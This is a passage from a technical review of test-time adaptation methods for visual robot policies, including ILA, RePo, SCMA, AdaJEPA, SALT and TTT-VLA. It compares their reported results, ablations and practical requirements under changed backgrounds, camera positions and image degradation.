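Without rewards, the denoiser did best with video backgrounds and covered images but worst with a moving camera. It uses a different base policy, Dreamer, which may explain part of the gap. MoVie and PAD tied overall with a moving camera, but MoVie scored higher on three tasks, including finger spin (896 to 603), and much lower on cartpole swing-up.

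Yang and colleagues did not test MoVie on a real robot. The only real-robot evidence for the denoiser comes from recordings of an arm grasping an apple. With fruit in the background, the denoiser reduced an inverse dynamics model's squared error in predicting actions from 3.75 to 3.52. The reduction was about half as large in two tests with altered lighting. These tests did not measure whether the denoiser would help the arm grasp the apple more often.

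### Other ways to deal with a moved camera

Engineers can prepare an encoder for new viewpoints before deployment if they have suitable data. In *Learning View-Invariant World Models for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Pang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained two encoders on images of the same scene from several cameras. One learns to encode the state of the scene and the other the viewpoint, and a decoder combines the state from one image with the viewpoint from another to reconstruct a third. The policy receives only the state encoder's output. Pang and colleagues report that it performed robustly with the camera turned by 10 to 90 degrees, with a shaking camera and on a real robot. MoVie doesn't need images from several cameras, but it has to adapt again in each new setting.

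Several methods use explicit three-dimensional geometry to restore the training view, leaving the policy fixed. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) requires the positions and lens settings of both the old and the new camera. *Homeward* (2026) works without calibrating the new camera but needs a model of the robot, one reference image and a calibration of the training camera. Unlike an affine transformation, such methods can represent near and distant objects shifting by different amounts when the camera moves. Another reason to change the image instead of the policy, given in *GS-VLA* (2026), is that fine-tuning for new views might destroy manipulation skills the policy already has.

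### When the dynamics model can safely change

*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) updated both the encoder and the dynamics model and improved performance in most tests, although MoVie's ablation suggests that the dynamics model should stay frozen. The system encodes the current image and a goal image, then searches for actions that it predicts will produce features close to the goal's. After each short sequence of actions, it takes one gradient step on the forward-prediction loss, changing only selected layers, and plans again. The weights reset after every episode.

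The difference probably comes from how the two systems choose actions. TD-MPC's reward estimates are fixed and require the original features. AdaJEPA encodes the goal and the current image with the same updated encoder, so a change to the features affects both when they are compared. AdaJEPA also updates the encoder much more conservatively. To prevent collapse, Wang and colleagues treat the target feature as a constant when they compute the gradient, but removing this precaution made little difference with a single step per plan.

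*Sandwich-Residuals* (Soni, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) reran AdaJEPA on PushT, a simulated task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block into position. With blurred images, the better of AdaJEPA's two versions raised success from 50% to 83%. When the block was changed from grey to red, adaptation lowered success from 14% to 10%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model relies on colour to tell the block from a fixed marker of the same shape. In their own ablations, they found that updating only the dynamics model worked less well for visual changes, because the error starts in the encoder.

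However, including the encoder may help only a little. In *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction*, Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026) tested AdaJEPA's loss under seven kinds of image corruption. The table lists success rates for two world models on PushT and one each on a reaching-arm task and a task of navigating between two rooms.

| Task | Frozen | Dynamics model updated | Encoder updated too |
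|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, first model | 58.5% | 62.4% | 63.5% |
| PushT, second model | 47.8% | 58.3% | 60.7% |
| Reaching | 52.8% | 60.3% | 62.3% |
| Two rooms | 61.0% | 57.6% | 57.1% |

Adaptation lowered success in the two-room task in both cases. Mete and colleagues argue that a low prediction error does not guarantee good plans. The model learns only from actions that the planner chose, so it can predict the results of those actions well and still be wrong about the actions that would reach the goal. They add a second loss, which is lower when the model predicts that the planner's candidate plans will end closer to the goal. If the model overestimates how close a plan will get, the robot tries the plan and the prediction loss then corrects the model. This raised success with the second PushT model from 58.3% to 74.0% when only the dynamics model was updated, although prediction errors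 on the robot's own transitions were not consistently lower. The second loss did not reverse the drop in success in the two-room task.

Soni and colleagues froze both the encoder and the dynamics model and trained small correction networks before and after the dynamics model. These networks have about 100,000 weights, while AdaJEPA updates 3.7 to 9.9 million in the same models. Over 21 conditions, the average success rate was 49.2% without adaptation, 65.0% with the correction networks and 68.2% with the better version of AdaJEPA. The gap between the two methods was wider under purely visual changes such as blur, where AdaJEPA reached 83% and the correction networks 73%. Soni and colleagues attribute this to the frozen encoder distorting or losing information that later corrections cannot fully restore.

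They also turned the camera by 10 degrees in a simulated cube-moving task. The frozen model succeeded in 54% of attempts, their method in 56%, and the two versions of AdaJEPA in 51% and 52%. With 150 attempts per method, these differences are too small to rank the methods.

If the physics changes and the images do not, it makes sense to do the reverse of MoVie and update the dynamics model while keeping the encoder frozen. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) does this, and it reduced prediction error by 45% to 99% across eight changes in dynamics. But an unfamiliar tablecloth may change both the images and the physics for a robot, and prediction error alone does not show whether the encoder or the dynamics model is wrong.

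## Matching new observations to the training data

PAD and MoVie train the encoder on how features change from one step to the next, but some errors don't affect those changes. In the brightness example, a shifted camera added 1 to every reading, which caused no prediction errors but made the policy miss its target. The error is easy to find if the robot also has a record of its training features. If the object starts equally often on either side of its target, the training features average 0 and the new ones average 1.

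Three methods use such a record, or a model of it, as the target for adaptation. Invariance through Latent Alignment (ILA) and RePo change the encoder until its features resemble those from training. Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation (SCMA) keeps the encoder fixed and changes its input image.

### Random actions in both scenes

ILA is the method that Yoneda and colleagues tested against PAD. It works with any trained policy that has an encoder and a control head, and the policy does not need an auxiliary task during training. The procedure is:

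1. In the training scene, the robot takes random actions. The program encodes the images and stores each transition as the features before, the action and the features after.
2. The program trains a forward and an inverse dynamics model on the stored transitions for 100,000 steps.
3. In the new scene, the robot takes random actions again.
4. A new network, the discriminator, learns to give high scores to stored training features and low scores to features from the new scene.
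5. The encoder learns to produce features that get higher scores and that also fit the two dynamics models, which stay fixed during this update.

The program repeats the last three steps many times. The control head never changes.

In symbols, with z for a stored training feature, o and o′ for consecutive images from the new scene, and D for the discriminator, the adversarial part of the objective is:

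J_adv = mean of D(z) + mean of [1 − D(encoder(o))]

The discriminator maximizes this quantity and the encoder minimizes it. The dynamics-consistency part is:

J_dyn = mean of ‖forward(encoder(o), a) − encoder(o′)‖² + ‖inverse(encoder(o), encoder(o′)) − a‖²

The full problem is to find the encoder that solves:

min over encoder of [ max over D of J_adv + J_dyn ]

This form of J_adv comes from the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far, on average, the features in one set would have to move to match the other set. Suppose the features in the brightness example were spread evenly between −2 and 2 in training. When the light is half as strong, they lie between −1 and 1, and the distance is 0.5. Raising the encoder's weight w from 1 to 1.5 halves the distance to 0.25, and at w = 2 the distance is zero and the policy works again.

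The distance is also zero at w = −2. The features have the right spread, but every position is mirrored, so the policy would push the object away from its target. The dynamics loss is meant to rule out such incorrect matches. If the robot moves the object by +1, the mirrored feature changes by −1, so the inverse model predicts the opposite of the robot's actual action.

Taking random actions in both scenes should produce a similar mixture of postures. If the walker walked in the training record but lay on the floor in the new one, the discriminator could separate the two sets by posture, and the encoder would learn to disguise the posture. However, a walker acting at random hardly ever stands up, so the record contains few of the states that a good policy visits. Yoneda and colleagues were surprised that the method worked so well anyway. It may work because the correction for a new background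 is much the same whatever the walker is doing.

### Half the lost return, and a real arm

Yoneda and colleagues applied ILA to three kinds of policy on nine DeepMind Control tasks, using Distracting Control Suite backgrounds at full intensity. The table gives average returns.

| Policy | Training scene | New background, no adaptation | New background, ILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 498 | 214 | 311 |
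| DrQ-v2 | 961 | 226 | 595 |
| SVEA | 852 | 450 | 732 |

ILA recovered half of the lost return for DrQ-v2 and 70% for SVEA. It raised the score in 26 of the 27 combinations of policy and task, and in the other the score fell from 163 to 146. A few published scores exceed 1,000, which should be the maximum, but the excess is too small to affect these comparisons.

ILA also outperformed PAD on the policies that Yoneda and colleagues trained jointly with inverse dynamics for the comparison. It raised their average return by 212 points with new backgrounds, 172 with new colours and 93 with a moved camera, at least three times PAD's gain in each case. However, ILA first has to explore the new scene at random, while PAD adapts as the policy does its task.

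The real-robot test involved an even larger change. Yoneda and colleagues trained an SVEA policy to reach a red disc with a simulated Fetch robot, then ran it on a real UR5, an arm of a different make. The policy received images of the table from one camera in front of the robot and moved the gripper in small horizontal steps. Without adaptation, it repeated the same action regardless of the image, pushing the gripper to the edge of the table, and succeeded in 3 of 20 episodes (15%). After random exploration and ILA, it succeeded in about 18 of 20 (90%).

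Chance could not plausibly explain a difference of that size. However, the test covers only one simple task, and an episode counted as a success if the gripper's tip overlapped the disc in the camera's view. The result is still interesting because inverse dynamics does little to train an encoder to represent a target that never moves. A discriminator compares whole feature vectors, so it can detect changes in the disc's features even though the disc plays no part in the robot's movements.

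### The discriminator does nearly all the work

To find out which loss matters, Yoneda and colleagues removed one at a time, using DrQ-v2 policies on the same nine tasks.

| Change | No adaptation | Full ILA | Without dynamics loss | Without discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 228 | 602 | 615 | 176 |
| Colours | 234 | 536 | 534 | 117 |
| Camera position | 345 | 417 | 407 | 208 |

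Removing the dynamics loss made almost no difference, but removing the discriminator made the policies worse than no adaptation in all three conditions. Adapting with the dynamics loss alone lowered the score in 23 of the 27 combinations of task and visual change. On the running cheetah with new colours, the return fell from 193 to 4.

Yoneda and colleagues suggest that the dynamics loss helps only when the new features are already close to the old ones. The dynamics models learned from training features, so their predictions and the resulting gradients are unreliable when the new features are far from those. The discriminator has this problem to a lesser degree because it trains on both the new and old features.

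They also suggest why the dynamics loss was barely needed. A new background may shift the features without affecting how they change from step to step, leaving little for the loss to correct. The brightness example suggests a related reason. The correct solution at w = 2 is much closer to the trained weight of 1 than the mirrored solution at w = −2 is, so an encoder that starts from its trained weights may find the correct match first even without the dynamics loss.

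The ablation seems to conflict with MoVie, which improved policies under camera changes with a frozen forward model and no discriminator. But MoVie updated the original encoder with a learning rate of 0.0000001, while Yoneda and colleagues list 0.0001 for DrQ-v2, a thousand times higher. MoVie also trained its forward model together with the encoder on the policy's own experience, rather than afterwards on random actions. A dynamics loss may be safe for small corrections and harmful for large ones, but no experiment has varied only the step size.

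Even the full method recovered only 12% of the lost return when the camera moved, compared with 51% when the background changed. ILA has no equivalent of MoVie's blocks for shifting and stretching the image.

### Why matching the whole distribution can mislead

ILA assumes that the robot visits similar states in both scenes. If the trained policy acts during adaptation, this assumption fails at the start, because a policy with a poor encoder ends up in states that a good policy avoids. *RePo* (Zhu, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2023) presents an adaptation method designed for this situation.

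Suppose the walker was upright in 80% of its training images and on the ground in 20%. In the new scene it falls immediately, so all the new images show it on the ground. To reproduce the full training distribution, the encoder has to give 80% of these images the features of an upright walker. The discriminator could then no longer distinguish the old features from the new ones, but the control head would output walking actions while the body was lying down.

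RePo requires less. The new features must lie within the support of the training features, meaning the range of values that occurred in training, but they don't have to occur equally often. Zhu and colleagues achieve this with a second network, τ, that assigns a weight to each training feature. The weights cannot be negative and must average 1. The method then looks for an encoder and a set of weights that make the new features match the reweighted training features:

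min over encoder and τ of distance(τ · P_train, P_new)

For the fallen walker, τ can be 0 for features of an upright walker and 5 for features of a walker on the ground. The average is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1, as required, and the reweighted training record contains only fallen walkers. The encoder can then represent each new image correctly without a penalty.

As their measure of distance, Zhu and colleagues use the χ² divergence, which leads to a loss that a program can estimate from samples:

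mean over training features of τ(x)f(x) − mean over new features of [f(x) + f(x)²/4] + λ(mean of τ(x) − 1)

The encoder and τ minimize this loss, while f and λ maximize it. The function f acts as a discriminator. For a fixed encoder and fixed weights, its best value is:

f(x) = 2(τ(x)p_train(x)/p_new(x) − 1)

This quantity is positive where the reweighted training features are more common than the new ones, negative where they are rarer, and zero where the two are equally common. The multiplier λ keeps the average weight at 1.

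With this extra freedom, an encoder could map every image to the same feature within the training range, and τ could put all its weight there. To prevent this collapse, Zhu and colleagues add pairs of images that show the same moment in the training scene and in the new scene. A squared-error loss trains the new encoder to match its features for the new-scene image to the old encoder's features for the training-scene image.

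A two-dimensional example illustrates the argument. The training features fill a square, and the new features should fill only half of it. Full distribution matching stretches the new features over the whole square, which conflicts with a dynamics loss that preserves the distances between neighbouring states. Support matching is compatible with the dynamics loss, and together they recover the right shape but may leave it in the wrong place within the square. A few known pairs determine its position.

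### RePo's results and its paired images

RePo is a reinforcement-learning algorithm built on Dreamer. It trains a compact internal state to predict rewards and future states, and penalizes information in that state that could not have been predicted from the past. A video playing behind the robot is unpredictable and irrelevant to the reward, so the state tends to omit it. The image encoder can still fail on a background that was not in its training data. Zhu and colleagues therefore update only the encoder after deployment and keep the recurrent model and the policy fixed.

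Policies for the two walker tasks and the running cheetah were trained on plain backgrounds, then adapted to scenes with natural videos. The encoder received 100 updates for every 500 steps in the new scene. On all three tasks, the policy nearly regained its full training performance within 50,000 steps, or about 10,000 updates.

Zhu and colleagues also tested simpler versions:

- Matching the full distribution gave lower returns than matching the support.
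- Without the paired images, both kinds of matching did worse because the features tended to collapse.
- The paired images alone were not enough.
- Adding the dynamics loss from ILA did not help. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the recurrent model interferes with its gradients.

The last result agrees with Yoneda and colleagues' ablation. But the comparison is weak evidence of how well ILA works, because the trained policy collected the new images in RePo's tests, whereas ILA uses random actions to avoid the mismatch that support matching is meant to tolerate.

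RePo's strong results depend on data that the other reward-free methods do not have. Zhu and colleagues collected ten paired trajectories for each task, or about 5,000 pairs at 500 decisions per episode. An expert policy chose the actions. Performance dropped with random actions, presumably because the pairs then covered fewer useful states.

A simulator can easily produce pairs by drawing the same state twice with different backgrounds. On a real robot, somebody would have to restore the original scene and repeat each movement exactly, or reproduce every real position in a simulator. Joint sensors provide most of the information needed for an arm alone, but if the task involves a cube or a drawer, somebody has to measure its position too. An engineer who can do this for thousands of images already has much of what is needed to compute a reward.

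### Cleaning the image instead of the features

All the methods described so far adapt a policy's own features, so a household robot with ten policies would need ten separate adaptations to the same living room. *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning* gives this as one reason to denoise images before they reach the policy. In principle, any policy trained on clean images could use the denoised ones.

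The denoiser learns from a frozen world model of the training scene. With ô for the denoised version of a cluttered image o, the two reward-free losses are, in simplified form:

L_sc = ‖ô_t − world(ô up to time t, actions before t)‖²

L_n = ‖o_t − corrupt(ô_t)‖²

The self-consistency loss L_sc compares the denoised images with the world model's reconstructions, given the actions the robot took. In the noisy reconstruction loss L_n, the second network, "corrupt", has to recover the cluttered image.

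The denoiser needs both losses. L_n keeps its output dependent on the camera observation, and L_sc prevents it from reducing L_n to zero by copying its input without cleaning it.

SCMA also addresses the problem of the fallen walker, because it compares the new images with what the world model predicts after the same actions, rather than with everything that happened in training. In theory, a different mixture of actions in the new scene is therefore not a problem. In practice, the world model only predicts sensibly in situations that resemble its training data.

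### What unpaired images cannot settle

The theorem in *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning* describes what the best possible denoiser can learn without pairs or rewards. It models a visual change as a function that turns each clean image into one cluttered image. Two such functions are "homogeneous" if they produce cluttered images with the same distribution after every sequence of actions. The theorem shows that a denoiser solves the matching problem if and only if it undoes some function homogeneous with the true one. The correct denoiser is always one of these solutions, but nothing in the images distinguishes it from the others.

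Suppose, for example, that the goal marker from the discussion of auxiliary tasks appears on the left in half of all episodes and on the right in the other half, and never moves during an episode. A denoiser could clean the image perfectly except for always drawing the marker on the wrong side. The cleaned images would still show the marker on each side half the time, as in training, and the arm would move exactly as the world model predicts. The second network could also recover the original image by swapping the sides back. Both losses would be as low as for the correct denoiser, but the arm would go to the wrong side in every episode.

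With five equally common marker positions, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to match the cluttered positions to the clean ones, and only one is correct. Unequal frequencies remove some of the ambiguity. If the marker is on the left in 70% of both training and new episodes, a denoiser that swaps the sides shows it on the right in 70%, which the world model can detect. Actions similarly help with anything the robot controls, because a denoiser that mirrors the arm also reverses the effect of every command.

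ILA would also miss this swap, because its discriminator compares only the overall distribution of features and its dynamics models only require the marker to stay where it is. In RePo, a single pair of images with the marker on the left would reveal the error. Rewards would reveal it too, because the arm would reach the marker in the cleaned image without receiving the expected reward.

The theorem shows that the losses permit such a swap, but ordinary training may never produce one. A convolutional network can copy a marker to the same place much more easily than it can move it across the image. Subtler errors are probably more likely, such as confusing two similar poses that are about equally common.

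The theorem's assumptions do not fit every test either. With a video in the background, the same pose appears in front of many different frames, so the change is not a fixed function of the clean image, and no network could recover the frame from the pose. If something covers a quarter of the image, the covered part is lost. Colour changes fit the assumptions much better, because each clean image has one recoloured version.

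### The scores with and without rewards

SCMA's main reported average on hard video backgrounds, 841, depends on rewards from the new scene. Without them, the average was 317. To use the rewards, *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning* adds a third loss, which trains the denoiser to produce images from which the world model predicts the rewards the robot received.

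The abstract calls the training unsupervised. This is accurate for the two image losses but not for the headline score of 841, which relies on rewards. That score cannot be compared fairly with those of PAD or MoVie, since neither method uses rewards. A fairer comparison would be with a policy that continues ordinary reinforcement learning in the new scene with the same rewards and number of steps.

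The score of 317 is about twice PAD's but below the scores of SVEA and SGQN, which do not adapt. Averaged over hard videos, random colours, a moving camera and covered images, the reward-free denoiser scored 432 and PAD 414. This 18-point advantage does not establish that cleaning the image is the better approach when there are no rewards, because the gaps on single visual changes are much larger and sometimes favour one method and sometimes the other.

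Without rewards, scores were highest for random colours and lowest for videos and covered images, as expected if it matters how well the theory fits the visual change. Rewards added 260 points for colours but more than 500 for videos and covered images, so they seem to have helped most where the images alone left the most ambiguity. They may also help simply by directing the denoiser's limited capacity towards the parts of the image that affect the task.

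### What the robot has to keep, collect and wait for

The three methods need different things from training and from the new scene.

| Method | What changes | Kept from training | Needed from the new scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILA | Encoder | Features and actions from random exploration | Random exploration |
| RePo | Encoder | Training images and their original encoder | The policy's own experience and ten paired trajectories |
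| SCMA | Denoiser in front of the policy | World model | 100,000 to 500,000 steps, with rewards for the best results |

Storage is a minor concern. Each of ILA's features has 100 numbers, so a million of them take about 400 megabytes, whereas a million stacks of three 84-by-84 colour frames, saved separately, would need more than 60 gigabytes. A world model replaces the stored record, but it requires training before deployment, and its errors become part of the target.

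Exploration is a bigger problem. Random movements were harmless for a UR5 that could only slide its gripper a short way over a table. They would be unacceptable for a robot carrying hot liquid, and they would make a two-legged robot fall over. It also has to be possible to run the random policy in the training scene, which is easy in a simulator but may not be if the training data came from human demonstrations.

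The number of steps matters just as much outside a simulator. If a robot receives 20 commands per second and each command counts as one step, RePo's 50,000 steps take 42 minutes, and SCMA would need between 83 minutes and almost seven hours. That may be reasonable for a robot that will work in the same room for years, but not for one that moves to a new room every day.

It is also unclear when to stop adapting. Yoneda and colleagues found that ILA's performance does not rise steadily with more updates. In a simulator, researchers can plot the return to see where it peaks, but a deployed robot has no such curve. The discriminator's score is a poor substitute because it measures how similar the features look, not whether each one belongs to the right state. An operator could run a few test episodes and count the successes, but that amounts to supplying a reward by hand.

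These drawbacks are easiest to accept when the visual change is permanent and the robot can practise before it starts work. If a lamp fails or the lens fogs up halfway through a task, the robot may collect only a few seconds of new images before its next mistake, far less data than any of the three methods used in its tests.

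## Adapting large vision-language-action policies during a task

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) usually plan many actions ahead but carry out only the first few before processing a new image. If a robot's lens fogs up halfway through a task, it may still have unexecuted actions from a plan made when the lens was clear. Lee and colleagues use these leftover actions to retrain the policy during the same attempt. Two other methods from 2026, TTT-VLA and VANE, are closer to PAD in that they learn from an auxiliary task, but they change only a small learned input and leave the image encoder unchanged.

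### Planning in chunks

Most VLAs learn largely by imitation, so a trained VLA typically has no critic, no auxiliary head for PAD to use and no forward dynamics model for MoVie to freeze. It is also slow, with SmolVLA and GR00T N1.7 each taking about 0.14 seconds to compute one plan on a data-centre graphics card, not counting any training during the task. The 2026 methods keep almost the whole network frozen.

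A policy's plan for its next several actions is called an action chunk. Suppose that a policy predicts six actions and executes three. Its first chunk covers time steps 1 to 6, and its second, made from a new image after step 3, covers steps 4 to 9, so the policy plans steps 4 to 6 twice. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, SmolVLA predicts 50 actions and executes eight, so 42 overlap with the next chunk. GR00T N1.7 predicts 16 and also executes eight.

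Many recent VLAs generate these chunks by flow matching. In training, the program mixes a demonstrated chunk A with random noise ε:

X = (1 − τ)A + τε

Here τ is a random number between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict ε − A from X, τ, the image, the instruction and the robot's joint state. After training, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in a few steps until a chunk remains.

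Each chunk starts from fresh noise, so consecutive plans can disagree even when the images are clear. *SEAM* (2026), which introduces a method for smoothing the transitions between chunks, gives an example in which one chunk begins to grasp an object from above and the next switches to grasping it from the side. A visual disruption makes the disagreement worse. For SmolVLA, Lee and colleagues found that the median normalized gap between overlapping plans rose from 0.17 just before a disruption to 0.44 at the first degraded image.

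### The old plan as a training target

Lee and colleagues call their method Self-supervised Adaptation from Leftover Trajectories (SALT). Once adaptation has started, the program does the following at each new image:

1. Take the unexecuted actions Y from the previous chunk.
2. Train the policy to predict Y from the new image, using five gradient steps.
3. Generate a new chunk from the same image with the updated policy.
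4. Execute the first few actions and keep the rest as the next target.

The loss is the policy's own flow-matching loss, with Y in place of a demonstration:

L = mean over τ and ε of ‖v(X, τ, o) − (ε − Y)‖²

In this formula, v is the network's prediction, o is the new image, and X = (1 − τ)Y + τε. The loss covers only the overlapping actions, and Y is a fixed label, like the recorded action in PAD.

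At the first degraded image, the target plan Y comes from the last clear image. To check whether Y is a good target, Lee and colleagues computed the plan the frozen policy would have made from a clear version of the same scene. Over 1,000 such moments, Y had a median distance of 0.64 from that plan, compared with 1.29 for the frozen policy's plan from the degraded image.

Only that first target is based on a clear image. The adapted policy produces each later one from degraded images. SALT therefore keeps its weight changes until the episode ends, so that what it learned from the first target can carry over to the later ones.

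### A few thousand adjustable numbers

SALT adjusts the cross-attention layers, which pass information from the image and instruction to the part of the network that generates actions. Unlike PAD, it leaves the image encoder unchanged. In the cross-attention layers, weight matrices called keys help determine which parts of the input influence the actions.

SALT splits each key matrix W into fixed directions U and V and a list of strengths σ, a standard operation called singular value decomposition. It then multiplies each strength by an adjustable factor:

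W = U · diag(σ · exp(β)) · Vᵀ, with β between −0.15 and 0.15

Each strength can therefore vary only between 86% and 116% of its trained value. SmolVLA has 2,560 of these factors and GR00T N1.7 has 24,576. The limit matters because the learning rate is high enough for five steps to move a factor across its whole range. All factors return to 1 before the next episode.

A gate decides when adaptation starts. It compares the image features at successive replanning points and computes how much each feature vector has changed direction:

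d = 1 − cosine similarity(previous features, current features)

The program standardizes these changes against 20 recordings made under normal conditions, then averages the standardized values. If the average exceeds a threshold, SALT starts updating and continues until the episode ends.

The gate is not very accurate. It started adaptation in 26.5% of SmolVLA's undisturbed episodes, and with GR00T it missed most cases of motion blur and fog. The false alarms did little harm, since success rates in undisturbed episodes changed by no more than one percentage point for either model. SmolVLA did about as well without the gate, averaging 54.5% success under disruption, compared with 53.2% with it.

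The gate mainly saves time. The robot waits while each chunk is produced, and an update increases that wait from 135 to 559 milliseconds for SmolVLA and from 140 to 724 milliseconds for GR00T. On Lee and colleagues' real arm, the 25 actions between replanning points last 0.83 seconds, so a half-second pause would be considerable.

### Five disruptions on LIBERO-10

In Lee and colleagues' main test, each disruption began 30% to 70% of the way through a normal run, affected both cameras and lasted until the end of the episode. The table gives success rates in percent, from 200 episodes per condition.

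| Condition | SmolVLA, frozen | SmolVLA, self-training | SmolVLA, BID | SmolVLA, SALT | GR00T, frozen | GR00T, self-training | GR00T, BID | GR00T, SALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 71.5 | 71.0 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Motion blur | 63.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 68.5 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 79.5 | 78.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 25.0 | 23.5 | 27.0 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 41.5 | 53.0 | 55.5 |
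| Zoom blur | 29.0 | 26.5 | 32.5 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 63.5 |
| Glass blur | 56.5 | 55.5 | 57.0 | 58.5 | 40.0 | 32.5 | 44.0 | 54.0 |
| Fog | 46.0 | 48.0 | 50.5 | 54.0 | 78.0 | 80.5 | 79.0 | 78.5 |
| Average of the five disruptions | 43.9 | 42.9 | 46.0 | 53.2 | 58.7 | 56.8 | 63.1 | 66.0 |

SALT recovered about a third of the success rate that each model lost under disruption. With 1,000 disrupted episodes per method, the average gains of 9.3 and 7.3 percentage points are too large to plausibly be due to chance, but a two-point gain on a single disruption is weak evidence of improvement. Most of the improvement came from the disruptions that hurt the frozen policy most.

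BID keeps the weights fixed, samples 16 candidate chunks and picks one partly for its agreement with the previous plan. It achieved 60% of SALT's gain on GR00T but only 23% on SmolVLA. The GR00T result suggests that following the previous plan provides much of the benefit there, with or without learning. BID also took 24 to 34 times as long per chunk as the frozen policy, far longer than SALT. None of the baselines executes the rest of the old chunk without using the degraded images. This would take little compute and might help for a second or two before the chunk ran out.

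### Training on the current prediction

The self-training control uses the same gate, weights and optimizer as SALT, but its target is the chunk that the policy has just predicted from the degraded image. That chunk already contains the errors caused by the disruption, so the update tends to reinforce whatever the policy was about to do. Average success fell slightly, to 42.9% for SmolVLA and 56.8% for GR00T. These drops are small enough to be chance, but self-training trails SALT by 10.3 and 9.2 points, which is too much to be chance. Taking gradient steps on the policy's own output is therefore not enough to help, and the target has to contain information that the current prediction lacks.

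Tests with other targets confirm this. When Lee and colleagues shifted the old plan by just four actions, SmolVLA's success rate fell to that of the frozen policy. A plan from another episode of the same task did no better, so the policy does not benefit from just any normal-looking movement. They also trained on the ideal target, the plan the policy would have made from a clear image, which is available only in simulation. This raised success to 56.9%, 3.7 points above SALT but still well below SmolVLA's undisturbed 71.5%. The remaining loss therefore comes largely from information the blurred images hide or from the limits of what a few thousand factors can correct.

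The changes also have to accumulate. A single update at the start of adaptation gave 45.5%, and restoring the trained weights at every replanning point gave 45.0%.

### A real arm with the lights off

Lee and colleagues also ran SmolVLA on a real SO-101 arm, which had to put two toy cats into cups, place a block in a drawer and close it, or stack blocks. They blurred or fogged the camera images digitally, switched off the room lights, or covered the overhead camera with a mesh. They ran 20 trials of each method for every combination of task and disruption. The tasks have several stages, so the main score gives partial credit, up to 1 for a completed task.

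SALT raised average progress from 0.49 to 0.61. The gain was similar for digital disruptions (0.46 to 0.61) and physical ones (0.51 to 0.62), so the method helps with more than artificial blur. Complete successes rose from 21 to 47 in 240 trials but remained rare, while self-training achieved 18. Without disruption, the frozen policy succeeded in 30 of 60 trials. On the stacking task, SALT succeeded in one of 80 disrupted trials.

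### When the first image is already degraded

Lee and colleagues repeated the LIBERO-10 test with the disruption present from the first image. SmolVLA succeeded in 32.5% of episodes without adaptation and 32.9% with SALT. When the disruption began a tenth of the way through instead, the success rate was 33.5% without adaptation and 50.0% with SALT. A short period of clear vision at the start therefore increased the gain from adaptation by about 16 percentage points.

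This fits the idea that the clear plan guides everything that follows, but one ablation complicates it. When Lee and colleagues skipped only the update that uses the clear plan, SALT still scored 48.9% in the main test, five points above the frozen policy. One possible reason is that a robot interrupted halfway is already making the right movement, so plans from degraded images at least continue it, while a robot that starts with bad vision has no movement to continue.

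SALT therefore solves a different problem from PAD, whose tests mostly used scenes that looked unfamiliar from the first frame onward. It would not help a robot that starts work in an unfamiliar kitchen, and it cannot correct a plan that has become wrong because somebody moved the cup. Its tests cover only image quality, lighting and a partly covered lens, not new backgrounds or moved cameras.

### A latent prompt that learns from the robot's position

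*TTT-VLA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses differences that are present from the start. It builds on π0.5, a flow-matching VLA, and cites PAD as a forerunner. The policy receives the image, the written instruction and a latent prompt, which is a block of learned vectors that do not correspond to words.

In the auxiliary task, state grounding, a separate part of the network predicts the position of the robot's hand and the state of its gripper from the image, the instruction and the latent prompt. The robot's sensors supply the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues moved the usual state input into the action-generating part of the network, because the auxiliary task would be trivial if its input contained the answer.

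As in PAD, the network learns the action task and the auxiliary task together. After deployment, however, only the prompt z changes:

z ← z − η · ∂L_state/∂z

In the version trained on a single type of robot, the state-grounding task shapes the prompt, and the action loss never updates it. The action-generating part learns to use the resulting prompt. The network hides the prompt from this part all the time at first, and half the time later. Without this precaution, adding a prompt could make the policy worse even before any adaptation.

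The main version of TTT-VLA adapts before the task rather than during it, despite its name. The unadapted policy first makes about 800 to 2,000 practice runs in the new environment. TTT-VLA then trains the prompt on recordings of these runs for 15 to 30 minutes on eight data-centre graphics cards, and the prompt stays fixed during the test. Zhang and colleagues also tried updating the prompt after each new observation, but success fell sharply, and they report that the prompt tends to collapse.

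They evaluated the method in SimplerEnv, a simulator for policies trained on recordings of real robots. Because the images are simulated, they differ from the training data throughout. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Test | π0.5 | Trained with a latent prompt, no updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm | 51.1 | 63.5 | 67.4 |
| WidowX arm, policy trained on nine robots | 22.8 | 28.5 | 31.6 |
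| Google Robot, scenes matched to reality | 67.5 | 68.9 | 72.4 |
| Google Robot, varied scenes | 58.1 | 58.6 | 60.1 |

On the WidowX arm, training with the prompt accounted for 12.4 of the 16.3 points gained over π0.5, and the updates accounted for the other 3.9. Zhang and colleagues compared 800 pairs of episodes, one in each pair with the updates and one without. In 145 pairs, only the adapted policy succeeded, and in 114, only the original did. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. However, the updates raised the average in all four tests, which makes a real but small benefit more likely.

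Many of the improvements came from single decisions. In one run, the two policies moved almost identically until the gripper had closed around a carrot. The original policy then kept pushing down against the table, while the adapted one lifted the carrot. Knowing the gripper's height and state would help with this decision, so the example fits the auxiliary task well. Zhang and colleagues did not test the method on a real robot.

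### Testing an update before using it

In VANE, Ji and colleagues change the prompt, the auxiliary task and the way updates take effect. They built it on a different VLA, QwenPi, and found that one prompt did not suit all tasks. Adapting a single state-grounded prompt on four WidowX tasks together lowered average success from 64.1% to 63.3%, while adapting a separate prompt for each task raised it to 66.1%. VANE therefore keeps a bank of eight prompts, and a small network selects and mixes two of them based on the current image and instruction.

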